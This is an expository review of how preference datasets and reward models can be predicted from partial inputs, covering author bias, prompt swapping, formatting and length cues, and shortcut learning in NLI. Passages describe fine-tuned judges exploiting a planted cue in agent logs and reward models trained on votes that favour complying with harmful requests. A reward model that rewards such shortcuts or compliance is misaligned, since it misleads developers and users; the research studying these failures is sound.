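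These expected win rates also provide a standard for judging whether a reward model favours an author too much. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) scored many chat models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with five reward models. Chat models with higher Elo ratings generally got higher scores, which supports the view that the reward models were partly recognizing quality. But some chat models scored far above their rating. The worst case was a version of Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters and extra preference training, which the researchers compared with GPT-4o-mini using this measure:

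mismatch = |reward model's win rate − expected win rate| / max(expected win rate, 1 − expected win rate)

The mismatch was between 0.51 and 0.64 for four of the reward models and 0.16 for the fifth. For example, if the Elo ratings implied a win rate of 40%, a mismatch of 0.64 would mean that the reward model gave Gemma 78%.

Zhu and colleagues then subtracted a constant from Gemma's scores to match the expected win rate, and used the corrected scores to relabel pairs for 20,000 prompts. Before the correction, emojis appeared 357 times in chosen responses and 150 times in rejected ones. Afterwards, the counts were 193 and 313. Bold text also went from being more common in chosen responses to being more common in rejected ones. The correction used no information about emojis or bold text, so a preference for an author can look like a preference for formatting, and vice versa.

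On the chat questions of RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtle differences in content and varied styles, reward models retrained on the corrected labels were 1.4 to 5.0 points more accurate than those retrained on the uncorrected labels. This suggests that at least some of the excess preference for Gemma was a mistake. However, Elo ratings are an imperfect standard because Arena's voters also respond to length and formatting.

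Pairs from a single model separate the effects of author and quality more cleanly. If the same model wrote both responses under the same settings, author identity can't predict the label, so a response-only baseline that still beats 50% must be using something else. PRISM contains both kinds of pair, so a tester could train one baseline on pairs with different authors and another on pairs with the same author, using equal numbers of training examples, and compare their accuracy. Later messages in a conversation may differ from first messages in other ways, so the tester should use only a few turns or match the pairs by topic and length.

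Using a single model does not remove other shortcuts, and even its instructions can leave a trace, as in RLCD, where the good and bad responses came from different instructions. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) instead reverses the usual link between model and label in some of its 82,000 preference pairs, combining a good response from a weaker model with a bad one from a stronger model. One way to get the bad response was to give the stronger model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. The result can be well written but answer the wrong question, which a classifier can't detect without the prompt. Reversed pairs have to be mixed with ordinary ones, because if every pair were reversed, the model that wrote a response would predict its label just as well.

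## How much preference can be predicted without the prompt?

On five well-known preference datasets, a simple classifier without access to the prompt achieves, on average, 77% of a trained reward model's gain over guessing. This figure describes the datasets and doesn't show whether reward models trained on them ignore prompts. Testing that requires giving a trained model the wrong prompt and checking whether its scores change. The two results can differ because a model may make little use of prompts even where they determine the label.

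### Response-only scores on named datasets

Few researchers seem to have published response-only scores for named preference datasets. The clearest are a by-product of *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study of which response features people reward in seven datasets. For five of the datasets, the study compared how well a reward model and several linear classifiers predicted the preference label. The reward model had three billion parameters and was fine-tuned on the prompts and responses. The classifiers used embeddings, which are lists of 1,536 numbers that an off-the-shelf model computes to represent a text's meaning.

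| Dataset | Reward model | Classifier, prompt and responses | Classifier, responses only | 32 features, responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.713 | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| Community | 0.769 | 0.715 | 0.711 | 0.687 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.687 | 0.674 | 0.671 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.833 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.717 |

Each score is an AUC, the probability that the classifier gives response A better odds in a random pair that A won than in one that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC tends to be higher than accuracy. On Community, for example, the reward model has an AUC of 0.769 but picks the preferred response 68.6% of the time. If the classifier's outputs are roughly normally distributed, the response-only average of 0.703 corresponds to an accuracy of about 65%, and the HH-RLHF score of 0.647 corresponds to about 60%.

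The response-only classifier achieves 98% of the reward model's gain over guessing on Arena votes, but only half on HH-RLHF. The remaining gap may come partly from advantages the reward model has besides seeing the prompt. It processes every word in order and adjusts all its layers to the task, while the classifier only computes a weighted sum of numbers from a fixed summary of each response. A cleaner comparison would fine-tune the same model twice, once with the prompts and once without.

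Also giving the classifier the prompt barely helped, raising the average from 0.703 to 0.704. This is weak evidence that prompts don't matter, because embeddings represent what a text is about, not whether an answer is good. Movva and colleagues also added terms that let the weight on each part of a response depend on the prompt. The average AUC, apparently over all seven datasets, rose only from 0.717 to 0.726, but on HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

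The researchers suspect that responses often reveal what the prompt asked for. A reply that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" shows both the destination and the budget. A response-only classifier may therefore sometimes be using how well a response fits its prompt, even when the prompt is hidden.

The researchers also filtered the pairs. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, where an embedding is unlikely to capture correctness. They kept only Reddit pairs in which the preferred comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other, and only each user's best and worst responses from PRISM. These wide margins probably make the labels easier to predict, so the scores could be lower on the full datasets.

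### Which differences between responses carry the signal?

The main purpose of the study was to find out which features people reward without starting from a list of suspects. The method has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of each response and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few features. Here it has 32 features, and about four of them are active in a typical pair.
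3. Show GPT-5 five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and ask what distinguishes the responses. Test the description on 300 other pairs and drop the feature if the two don't match.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the feature, with the difference in word count as a control.

The features contain no information from the prompt except what the responses repeat. All 32 together achieve 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing, averaged over the five datasets, and 84% of the gain of the response-only classifier that uses full embeddings. The share of the reward model's gain ranges from 30% on HH-RLHF to 93% on Arena. On most of these datasets, a few dozen differences that a person can name account for much of what a linear classifier can learn from the responses.

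Not all of the features that predict preference without the prompt are superficial. At equal length, refusing the request lowers a response's predicted win rate on Arena by 31 percentage points. On HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering lowers it by 14 points. Some users in Community explained their choices in writing. When a language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pairs, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

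Headings, lists and bold text also raise the predicted win rate on Arena by 19 points, much more than expected from the small formatting coefficients in Arena's own regression. That regression adjusts for which models wrote the answers, which may explain part of the difference. In Community, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of users prefer paragraphs.

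Other preferences change direction between datasets. Movva and colleagues compared them by having a language model judge which response showed a feature more strongly in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, but informality hurt a response in PRISM, where it had the largest effect of any feature compared. Reddit voters liked comments that stressed harms and negative consequences, while Community users disliked them.

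These reversals matter because developers often combine datasets. *RRM* (2024), a training method that also uses responses from other prompts, draws on 700,000 pairs that include both HH-RLHF and the Stanford comments. In such a mixture, opposite preferences for jokes could cancel out and cause a simple baseline to miss the cue, as opposite length preferences can within HH-RLHF. A larger model might still learn both preferences, because Reddit comments are easy to distinguish from chatbot replies.

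A preference that depends on the prompt can also look as if it depends only on the response. In Community, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. Three-quarters of the users describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. In the examples the researchers read, sustainability was unrelated to what the user had asked. The users may have been penalizing irrelevance, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize the topic itself, even when someone asks about it.

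The dislike of refusals on Arena did more direct harm. In most of the pairs with the strongest values of this feature, one response correctly refused a harmful request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. A reward model trained on the Arena votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. After the researchers swapped the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values, a new reward model scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other questions. A cue that predicts the label can thus reflect a real preference that a developer doesn't want a reward model to learn.

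### Swapping prompts under a finished reward model

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested a reward model instead of the data. The model, QRM-Llama3-8B, had done very well on benchmarks. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets, replaced only the prompts with randomly chosen ones, and recalculated the gap between the two responses' scores. On average, the gaps stayed close to their original values.

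This suggests that the preference came mostly from the responses, but the test has two weaknesses. The reward model had trained on these pairs, so it may have memorized some of the responses. Also, the two responses rarely include a right answer to a random prompt. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, neither answer from the egg example is useful, and there is no reason the gap between their scores should shrink to zero. A prompt that asks for a hard yolk is a better test because it reverses the correct choice. If the reward model still preferred six minutes, the request would not be affecting its choice.

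Mao and colleagues divide every score gap into two parts. The prompt-free gap depends only on the two responses, and the prompt-related gap is whatever remains under a particular prompt. An obvious way to get the prompt-free gap would be to average the score gap over many prompts. The trouble is that one extreme prompt can dominate the average. In an invented example, response A beats response B by 10 points under one prompt and loses by 1 point under nine others:

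- The mean gap is (10 − 9) / 10 = +0.1, which slightly favours A.
- The win probability is almost 100% under the first prompt and 27% under each of the others, so the mean is about 34%, which clearly favours B.

The average of the scores points the wrong way because a gap of 10 counts ten times as much as a gap of 1. In terms of probability, a gap of 10 is already close to certainty, and making it larger changes almost nothing. The researchers therefore define the prompt-free gap through probabilities. It is the number *d* for which

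average over prompts of σ(score gap − *d*) = 1/2

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. After *d* is subtracted, neither response has an advantage on average. The left-hand side falls steadily as *d* rises, so a program can find the answer by binary search. For the example, it is about −0.78:

| | One prompt | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 10 | −1 |
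| Prompt-free part | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Prompt-related part | 10.78 | −0.22 |
| Win probability from the prompt-related part | Almost 100% | 44% |

The win probabilities in the last row average 50%. If the score gap had been 2 under every prompt, the prompt-free part would have been 2 and the prompt-related part zero. In practice, the calculation gives more weight to prompts that could plausibly have produced the two responses, which reduces the problem of irrelevant prompts.

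### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

The same split can guide training. Ordinary training widens the total gap, regardless of which part grows. Mao and colleagues' method computes the prompt-free gap (chosen minus rejected) for each pair in a batch and sorts the pairs into a low group and a high group. It updates the reward model only on the low group, which includes pairs where the prompt-free part favours the rejected response. The other pairs return to the pool and can be reconsidered a limited number of times as the model changes.

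Suppose a reward model has begun to favour long responses. The program then sets aside pairs in which the longer response won, because their prompt-free gaps are now large. It still trains on pairs in which the shorter response won, since their gaps are small or negative, and this counteracts the length bias.

To test this, the researchers built a dataset from the Stanford comments in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs, and trained reward models with one billion parameters. The models averaged 50.6% on RewardBench with ordinary training and 55.8% with the new method.

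They also built a dataset in which the prompt had to matter. They copied pairs and swapped the labels in each copy. If the chosen response had been the longer one, they added an instruction to the copy's prompt to give the shortest possible response. Otherwise, they added an instruction to give the longest possible one. Since the same two responses appeared with both labels, no classifier could get both versions right without the prompt.

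| Training | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 52.0% |
| Original and swapped pairs, ordinary training | 46.4% |
| Original and swapped pairs, new method | 51.6% |

With ordinary training, the contradictory labels apparently erased some of what the model had learned from the original pairs. The new method avoided nearly all of that loss. But neither method produced a strong reward model. In all the experiments, scores on the hard chat questions were around 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The new method also discourages every large prompt-free gap, including those that arise because one response is plainly bad, which may be a legitimate signal.

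### Do reward models notice the wrong prompt?

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found evidence that reward models do use prompts. They tested six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters on responses from HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference. Each model scored every response under its own prompt and under four random prompts from the same dataset. The middle column gives the share of responses that scored highest under their own prompt, which would be 20% by chance. The last column gives the average drop in score under a wrong prompt, in standard deviations of the original scores.

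| Reward model | Own prompt scored highest | Drop under a random prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | 99% | 3.16 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | 98% | 3.60 |
| ArmoRM | 99% | 3.65 |
| URM | 99% | 3.25 |
| DPA | 94% | 3.37 |
| Tulu 3 | 88% | 1.09 |

The scores also fell, by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations, when the wrong prompt made a different request on a related subject. As a control, the researchers replaced the response with a fixed sentence thanking the user for the question. The original prompt then beat the random ones only about 20% of the time, so the high percentages can't be explained by some prompts raising the score of any response.

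Removing the marker that ends a response shrank the drop under a random prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use it. A tester who formats the text differently from the training data could easily conclude that a model ignores prompts when it doesn't.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measure the score of one response, while Mao and colleagues measure the gap between two, so their findings can both hold even though they seem to conflict. Suppose that two responses score 5 and 3 under their own prompt, and 1 and −1 under a random one. Both scores fall by 4 points, which clearly reflects the mismatch, but the gap is still 2, so the model's preference between the responses hasn't changed.

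The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score gaps between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't directly reward a model for penalizing off-topic responses. *Poolwise* trained models with 1.7 billion parameters using this loss and still found scores about two standard deviations lower under random prompts. The underlying language model presumably already represents whether a reply fits a question, and training makes use of that.

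A penalty that affects two responses to the same prompt equally doesn't help a developer choose between them, but it becomes useful for comparing responses to different prompts, the main subject of *Poolwise*. The researchers had six reward models each pick the top 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, then checked the picks against human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The picks averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each model score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average human rating of the picks for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

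The prompt seems to supply much of this information. Across prompts, the models' average scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When one generic instruction replaced all the prompts, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

### Removing a maths question or swapping it

Wrong prompts can also ruin a reward model's ranking of responses, at least in mathematics. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write eight solutions to each problem and a reward model pick the best. The reward model was given the solutions with the right question, no question, or the question from a different problem. The table gives the average accuracy of the picks on four sets of problems.

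| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, scores whole solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, scores each step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.4% |

Without the question, the Llama models kept 71% and 77% of the improvement from selection. With the wrong question, they lost all of it and did slightly worse than a single unselected solution. The Skywork models lost far fewer points, but they had only about two points to gain because the model that wrote their solutions was already strong. The larger Skywork model also lost its entire improvement.

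A worked solution usually restates the numbers and the goal, so a reward model can check the arithmetic without the question. A wrong question contradicts all eight solutions, so their ranking then depends on how each one conflicts with it. Xu and colleagues also found that changing only the numbers in a question could disturb the scores more than replacing the whole question, especially on grade-school problems. They conclude that reward models check consistency instead of understanding the problem. But comparing the numbers in a solution with those in the question is one useful way of using the prompt.

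These reward models learned from labels that marked single solutions as correct or incorrect, not from preference pairs, so the results may not carry over to chat. They do show that removing a prompt and swapping it are different tests. Removing it measures how well the model does with the response alone, while swapping it measures how strongly the model reacts when the prompt and response conflict. A tester who used only one could find the same Llama model nearly unaffected by the question or completely dependent on it.

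### How much of a conversation does a reward model use?

In a dialogue dataset, the prompt includes every earlier turn of the conversation, but a reward model may need only the last of them. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF, then hid increasing portions of each conversation, starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full conversation, 71.9% with half of it hidden and 68.5% with 90% hidden, but fell to 61.8% with 97% hidden.

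The researchers conclude too much from the small drop at 90%, which they take as a sign that the model has learned a shortcut and relies mainly on the response. Text was removed from the start of the conversation, so the last tenth remained, and that part often contains the user's latest request. The researchers' own analysis also found that the information needed to judge a response tends to be near the end. The model lost nearly seven more points between 90% and 97%, which suggests that it was using those final words. Even at 97%, though, it retained more than half of its advantage over guessing.

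Dou and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text contributes to the model's internal state at the final token, where it computes the score. Markers at the start and end of the conversation received 60–89% of the attention, depending on the layer, while the conversation itself received 5–22% and the response 6–20%. The conversation received at least as much attention as the response in six of the seven groups of layers, although the paper emphasizes how little the conversation received. The marker at the end of the conversation can also carry information about the text before it, so low attention to the words themselves doesn't mean that they have no effect on the score.

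The paper also reports that the model pays more attention to the conversation when it judges a pair correctly, but the published figures don't support this conclusion either. The attention values for the ten parts of the conversation add up to about 1 for both correct and incorrect judgments, so they show how attention was distributed within the conversation, not how much the conversation received in total.

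Their proposed training method, AttnRM, uses a language model to mark the parts of each conversation that matter for judging the response. It then adds two terms to the reward model's loss, one that encourages attention to those parts and one that keeps the attention from concentrating on a few words. The researchers used the resulting reward model to train a chat model and compared its answers with those of a chat model trained with an ordinary reward model.

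| Prompts | AttnRM wins | Ties | AttnRM loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| Helpfulness | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 62% | 9% | 29% |

Ordinary training seems to leave useful information in the prompt unused, and these results are better evidence of that than the attention values are. But part of the gain may come from the language model that marked the relevant passages, since its judgments gave AttnRM information that the preference labels don't contain.

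## What does a high or low partial-input score prove?

A high partial-input score proves only that the visible part of each record predicts the label. It doesn't prove that the cue behind the score is a bad reason to prefer a response, or that a model trained on complete records relies on the cue. People often infer both from the score, but each claim needs its own evidence. A low score proves even less, because a dataset can contain a simple cue that no partial-input baseline can find.

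### When is a cue a good reason?

In natural language inference, the label depends on both sentences by definition, so a high hypothesis-only score is suspicious. Preference labels need not depend on the prompt, since raters can often tell without reading it that a response is garbled, insulting or thin, and they are right to mark it down. A response-only baseline should therefore score above 50% even on a perfectly labelled preference dataset, but nobody knows how far above. A score of 65% might come entirely from sound judgments about fluency and detail, entirely from raters' preference for bold type, or from any mixture of the two.

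Gardner and colleagues, whose z-test assumes that no single feature should predict the label, would count all of these correlations as spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in a film review. It usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader knows that it can also be sarcastic or negated. A classifier that relies on the word alone has learned how people tend to write reviews rather than how sentences express opinions. Their argument is about testing whether a machine understands language, and they agree that the word is useful to someone who just wants accurate sentiment labels.

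*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) extends this view. A model that can exploit single words can also exploit some combinations of words, so those combinations should count as spurious too. There is no obvious length at which to stop, since a long enough combination is the whole text.

This view doesn't apply well to preference data. Someone could write a set of reviews in which "amazing" is sarcastic as often as it is sincere. Doing the same for garbled text would require prompts for which the garbled response is better half the time. Almost no such prompts exist, and a reward model trained on them would be worse at predicting preferences. Predicting preferences is closer to the case in which Gardner and colleagues accept the cue.

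Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes whether a feature predicts the label from whether changing the feature would change the label. Suppose 60% of pizza reviews are positive and 60% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. The word "amazing" also predicts a positive label, and replacing it with "greasy" reverses the opinion. Only the correlation with "pizza" is an artifact worth removing. Both words can be equally correlated with the label, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the task.

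Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define two measures that help here:

- **Necessity:** in an example with both the feature and the label, how likely is the label to change if someone replaces the feature?
- **Sufficiency:** in an example with neither, how likely is adding the feature to produce the label?

A director's name in a film review is rarely necessary or sufficient for the label. The word "not" in an NLI hypothesis is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient for one. In preference data, a trailing space is like the director's name, because it should never matter. A refusal is more like "not". If someone asks how to build a bomb, replacing a refusal with instructions should make the response lose, but adding a refusal to an answer about boiling eggs should also make that answer lose. A good reward model's score therefore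 has to depend on both the refusal and the request.

### How can a tester check whether a cue is legitimate?

One way to test whether a feature is a legitimate reason to prefer a response is to change that feature, keep the content the same, and ask people which version they prefer. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with their rewritten pairs, people usually chose the more structured version but rejected padding and jargon. By this test, structure is a legitimate reason for preference and padding and jargon are not, at least for the short English questions in the study.

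The difficulty is keeping the content the same. The double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used comes from Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, even when asked to change only something else. To show why this matters, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how a reward model responded to the opening vowel, which should make no difference. These are its scores for one review:

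| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten to start with a consonant | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again to start with a vowel | Yes | No | −5.6 |

If we compare the original with the first rewrite, an opening vowel appears to lower the score by two points. If we compare the two rewrites, we get the correct effect, zero, because GPT-4o has cleaned up both. Comparing rewrites works if the rewriter makes the same unrequested changes in both directions and those changes affect the score independently of the feature being tested. Rewriting for length may violate the first condition, since a model that shortens a text can drop facts that it would not add when lengthening one.

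Matched pairs can also exaggerate a preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people liked structure more and jargon less in the rewritten pairs than in the reward models' training data. They suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs between the responses.

A statistical adjustment takes less work than rewriting. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) models users' choices between chatbot answers with separate terms for judged accuracy and style. At equal accuracy on an average prompt, making an answer one standard deviation longer adds 0.39 to its log-odds of winning, for a win rate of about 60%. The effect has a standard deviation of 0.30 across users, so if their tastes follow a bell curve, about one user in ten prefers shorter answers. Extra words can improve an answer in ways other than accuracy, so the 60% still reflects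 a liking for both detail and length.

Another test uses prompts that ask for the opposite of the suspected shortcut, such as a single-sentence answer when the shortcut is length. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of ordinary pairs. If it wins only 25% of the pairs where the prompt asks for a single sentence, raters were probably using length as a sign of detail and stopped when the user didn't want detail. If it still wins 58%, they were favouring length against the user's wishes.

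*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a common correction for length bias in benchmarks that does not make this distinction. The correction fits a regression that predicts preferences partly from length, then drops the length term, even when the user asked for a long answer. But the opposite-prompt test works only for features that users might sensibly want reversed, so it does not work for garbled text, which hardly anyone asks for.

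Outside measures of quality can also help determine whether style is a bias or a sign of quality, which style control in Chatbot Arena couldn't do. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French government-backed arena Compar:IA, therefore compares the arena's rankings with external leaderboards. Closer agreement after adjusting for style would suggest that style had been a distraction, while worse agreement would suggest that the adjustment had removed real information about quality. But a leaderboard of capabilities may not measure readability, which voters are entitled to value.

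### Do models trained on the full input rely on the cue?

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue that a strong hypothesis-only baseline reveals little about a model that also gets the premise. They compare such a model to a person who may learn a task properly even from examples that make cheating possible.

To test such a model, they picked SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only network or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, since these were most likely to contain cues. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. In one hypothesis, a little girl rides her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, so the correct label was contradiction. The new premise puts her in the Sahara, so the correct label is entailment. A model that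 relied on cues in the hypothesis would still predict the old label.

RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, labelled 73% of the 300 edited examples correctly. It did about as well on 300 edited examples from a related task, which asks whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A word-based classifier that saw the full text scored only 16% and 24% on the two sets, so new giveaway words in the edits don't explain RoBERTa's accuracy.

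The title's "but they don't" is a little strong. RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test, about 18 points higher than on the edited examples. On the 50 examples whose label changed from neutral to entailment, it scored just 42%. Crowdworkers often made hypotheses neutral by adding details, and RoBERTa may have kept treating such details as unsupported even when the new premise confirmed them. The paper concludes more cautiously that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring context but can't prove that it is.

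Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced hand editing with an automatic procedure, the counterfactual attentiveness test. For NLI, it works like this:

1. Take the examples that the model labels as entailment or contradiction.
2. Replace each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The two sentences are now almost always unrelated, so the correct label is neutral.
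3. Run the model again and count how many of its predictions change.

The other tasks have their own equivalent of neutral. In reading comprehension, for instance, a question paired with a random passage should get "no answer". These are some of the results for models fine-tuned on each dataset:

| Dataset | Partial-input score above the majority baseline | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
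| RTE (NLI) | Up to 10.5 points | 97–100% |
| MultiNLI | Up to 26 points | 47–82% |
| Three reading-comprehension datasets | 32–71 points | Over 95% |

Models mostly used the part of the input that the baseline omits when the partial-input score was low, but when the score was high, some used it and others didn't. For example, the questions in the reading-comprehension datasets revealed far more about the correct answers than the hypotheses in MultiNLI did, yet the outputs of models trained on those datasets nearly always changed when the passage was changed.

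Exposure to a dataset can reduce a model's attentiveness. GPT-3 changed 93% of its predictions on MultiNLI when its prompt contained no labelled examples, but only 62% when it contained nine, even though its ordinary accuracy had risen.

However, a random swap is a crude edit. A model that only counted shared words would pass easily, because random sentences share few. Elazar and colleagues also had to leave out SNLI because its captions are so alike that only 70% of the 50 swapped pairs they checked were neutral. Preference pairs add another problem, because they have no label that means "unrelated".

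A model can fail a test built to detect a shortcut for reasons unrelated to that shortcut. Joshi and colleagues tested one RoBERTa model on two sets of examples in which the hypothesis repeats words from the premise without following from it. The model was right on 93.6% of the MultiNLI examples but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a purpose-built set. The HANS examples also require understanding passive sentences and words like "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI, so part of the failure may have nothing to do with shared words. Rewritten prompts could cause the same problem if they are harder to follow than the originals.

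Double rewriting is a more direct test for reward models. Reber and colleagues compared it with the usual method, which subtracts the average score of short responses from that of long ones. The usual method gave much larger effects for length on several leading reward models, and they conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. Zhao and colleagues' results are hard to explain that way. When they retrained their reward models with a penalty for length, accuracy became much more even between pairs where the longer response was preferred and pairs where the shorter one was. The result from rewriting also depends on how GPT-4o lengthens a text, since a reward model could give no extra score for that kind of padding and still give higher scores for the kind in its training data.

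### What happens when researchers plant a cue?

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, built nine training sets, each with an irrelevant pattern in either 10% or 90% of the data. They trained three Llama models on each set, separately using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates the chosen responses, DPO, and KTO, which is related to DPO but learns from responses individually marked good or bad. They tested the models on a wider range of questions. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the three models, first with the pattern in 10% of the training data and then in 90%.

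| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7% | 77.5 → 78.1% | 80.2 → 80.7% |
| Maths: correct answers are all between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3% | 78.7 → 77.9% | 80.0 → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3% | 31.1 → 30.2% | 30.4 → 31.7% |
| Questions about a document: the chosen answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8% | 30.9 → 28.4% | 30.7 → 20.0% |

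For most of these patterns, going from 10% to 90% hardly lowered accuracy, and in some cases accuracy rose. The "no answer" pattern lowered accuracy the most because it competes with the right answer, whereas a model can add a date and still be correct.

The study reveals little about whether the trained models relied on dates, because it measured accuracy, not how often they added dates. A model that put a date in every reply could have kept its score. The results show that a strong cue need not ruin a model's accuracy, but they don't show that the models ignored the cue. They also complicate the paper's view that SFT holds up better on document questions, since SFT usually had the highest accuracy there but also by far the largest drop in accuracy.

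*Auditing Failure Attribution* measured reliance directly, though on a different task, in which a judge reads the log of an AI agent's run and names the step where the agent went wrong. In 311 of the logs, the benchmark's makers had inserted the errors, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning stops at the faulty step. A rule that always names the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% without fine-tuning, while four judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored between 99.7% and 100%.

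The researchers then moved the cue but not the error, by filling in the missing reasoning after the error with plausible text that ran to the end of the log. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, while the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99. Before fine-tuning, one of their base models had lost only 4.5 points, so the added text itself can't explain most of the drop, and the judges had learned the cue from the labels.

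Yet at most 8.4% of the judges' answers followed the cue to the new last step. The wrong answers were instead spread over steps after the error. A tester who counted only the answers that followed the cue would have concluded that the judges barely used it, but their loss of accuracy showed that they did.

A reward model trained on preference pairs is much like the fine-tuned judges, because it learns what to reward from the labels. A chat model that compares two responses without being trained on the dataset is more like GPT-4.1. A tester could adapt the test by taking pairs in which the chosen response has a list and the rejected one is prose, swapping the layouts without changing the content, and measuring how far the reward model's accuracy falls. Giving the same edited pairs to a judge that wasn't trained on the dataset would show how much of the fall comes from the editing.

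### What can a low score miss?

A score near 50% shows only that one classifier found nothing useful in the part it saw. Feng and colleagues illustrated how little this rules out by adding code words to SNLI, one to each premise and one to each hypothesis. The combination gives away the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
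| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a single code word doesn't reveal the label. Neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only baseline can use the code, but a model that sees both sentences can get every label right without understanding either.

Feng and colleagues then looked for such cues in the original SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% with the last noun of the premise added. The extra 4.5 points equal 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the added noun is "camera". People in the training captions tend to smile at cameras, so the classifier correctly chose contradiction. Feng and colleagues regard the noun as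 useless to a human reader. That seems too strict, because in another of their examples the noun "train" is a reasonable hint when the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys.

Ordinary language can hide a cue in the same way. In Eisenstein's restaurant review example, "is great" and "isn't disappointing" are positive, while "isn't great" and "is disappointing" are negative. If all four are equally common, no word predicts the label on its own, although swapping "is" with "isn't" or "great" with "disappointing" reverses it.

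A preference dataset could have the same structure. Suppose every pair contains one response with a list and one in prose. Half the prompts ask for instructions, and the list always wins. The other half ask for a condolence message, and the prose always wins.

| What the classifier sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Layout of both responses | 50% |
| Type of prompt | 50% |
| Layout and type of prompt | 100% |

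A response-only classifier would also score 50% if the wording of the responses didn't reveal the type of prompt. In real data it often would, since a condolence message is easy to recognize. A classifier that uses the wording might therefore find a pattern that a layout-only baseline misses. The 50% also depends on the even split between prompt types. If 70% of the prompts asked for instructions, picking the list would be right 70% of the time, even with the same rater preferences. Fitting the layout baseline separately for each type of prompt would expose the pattern in either case.

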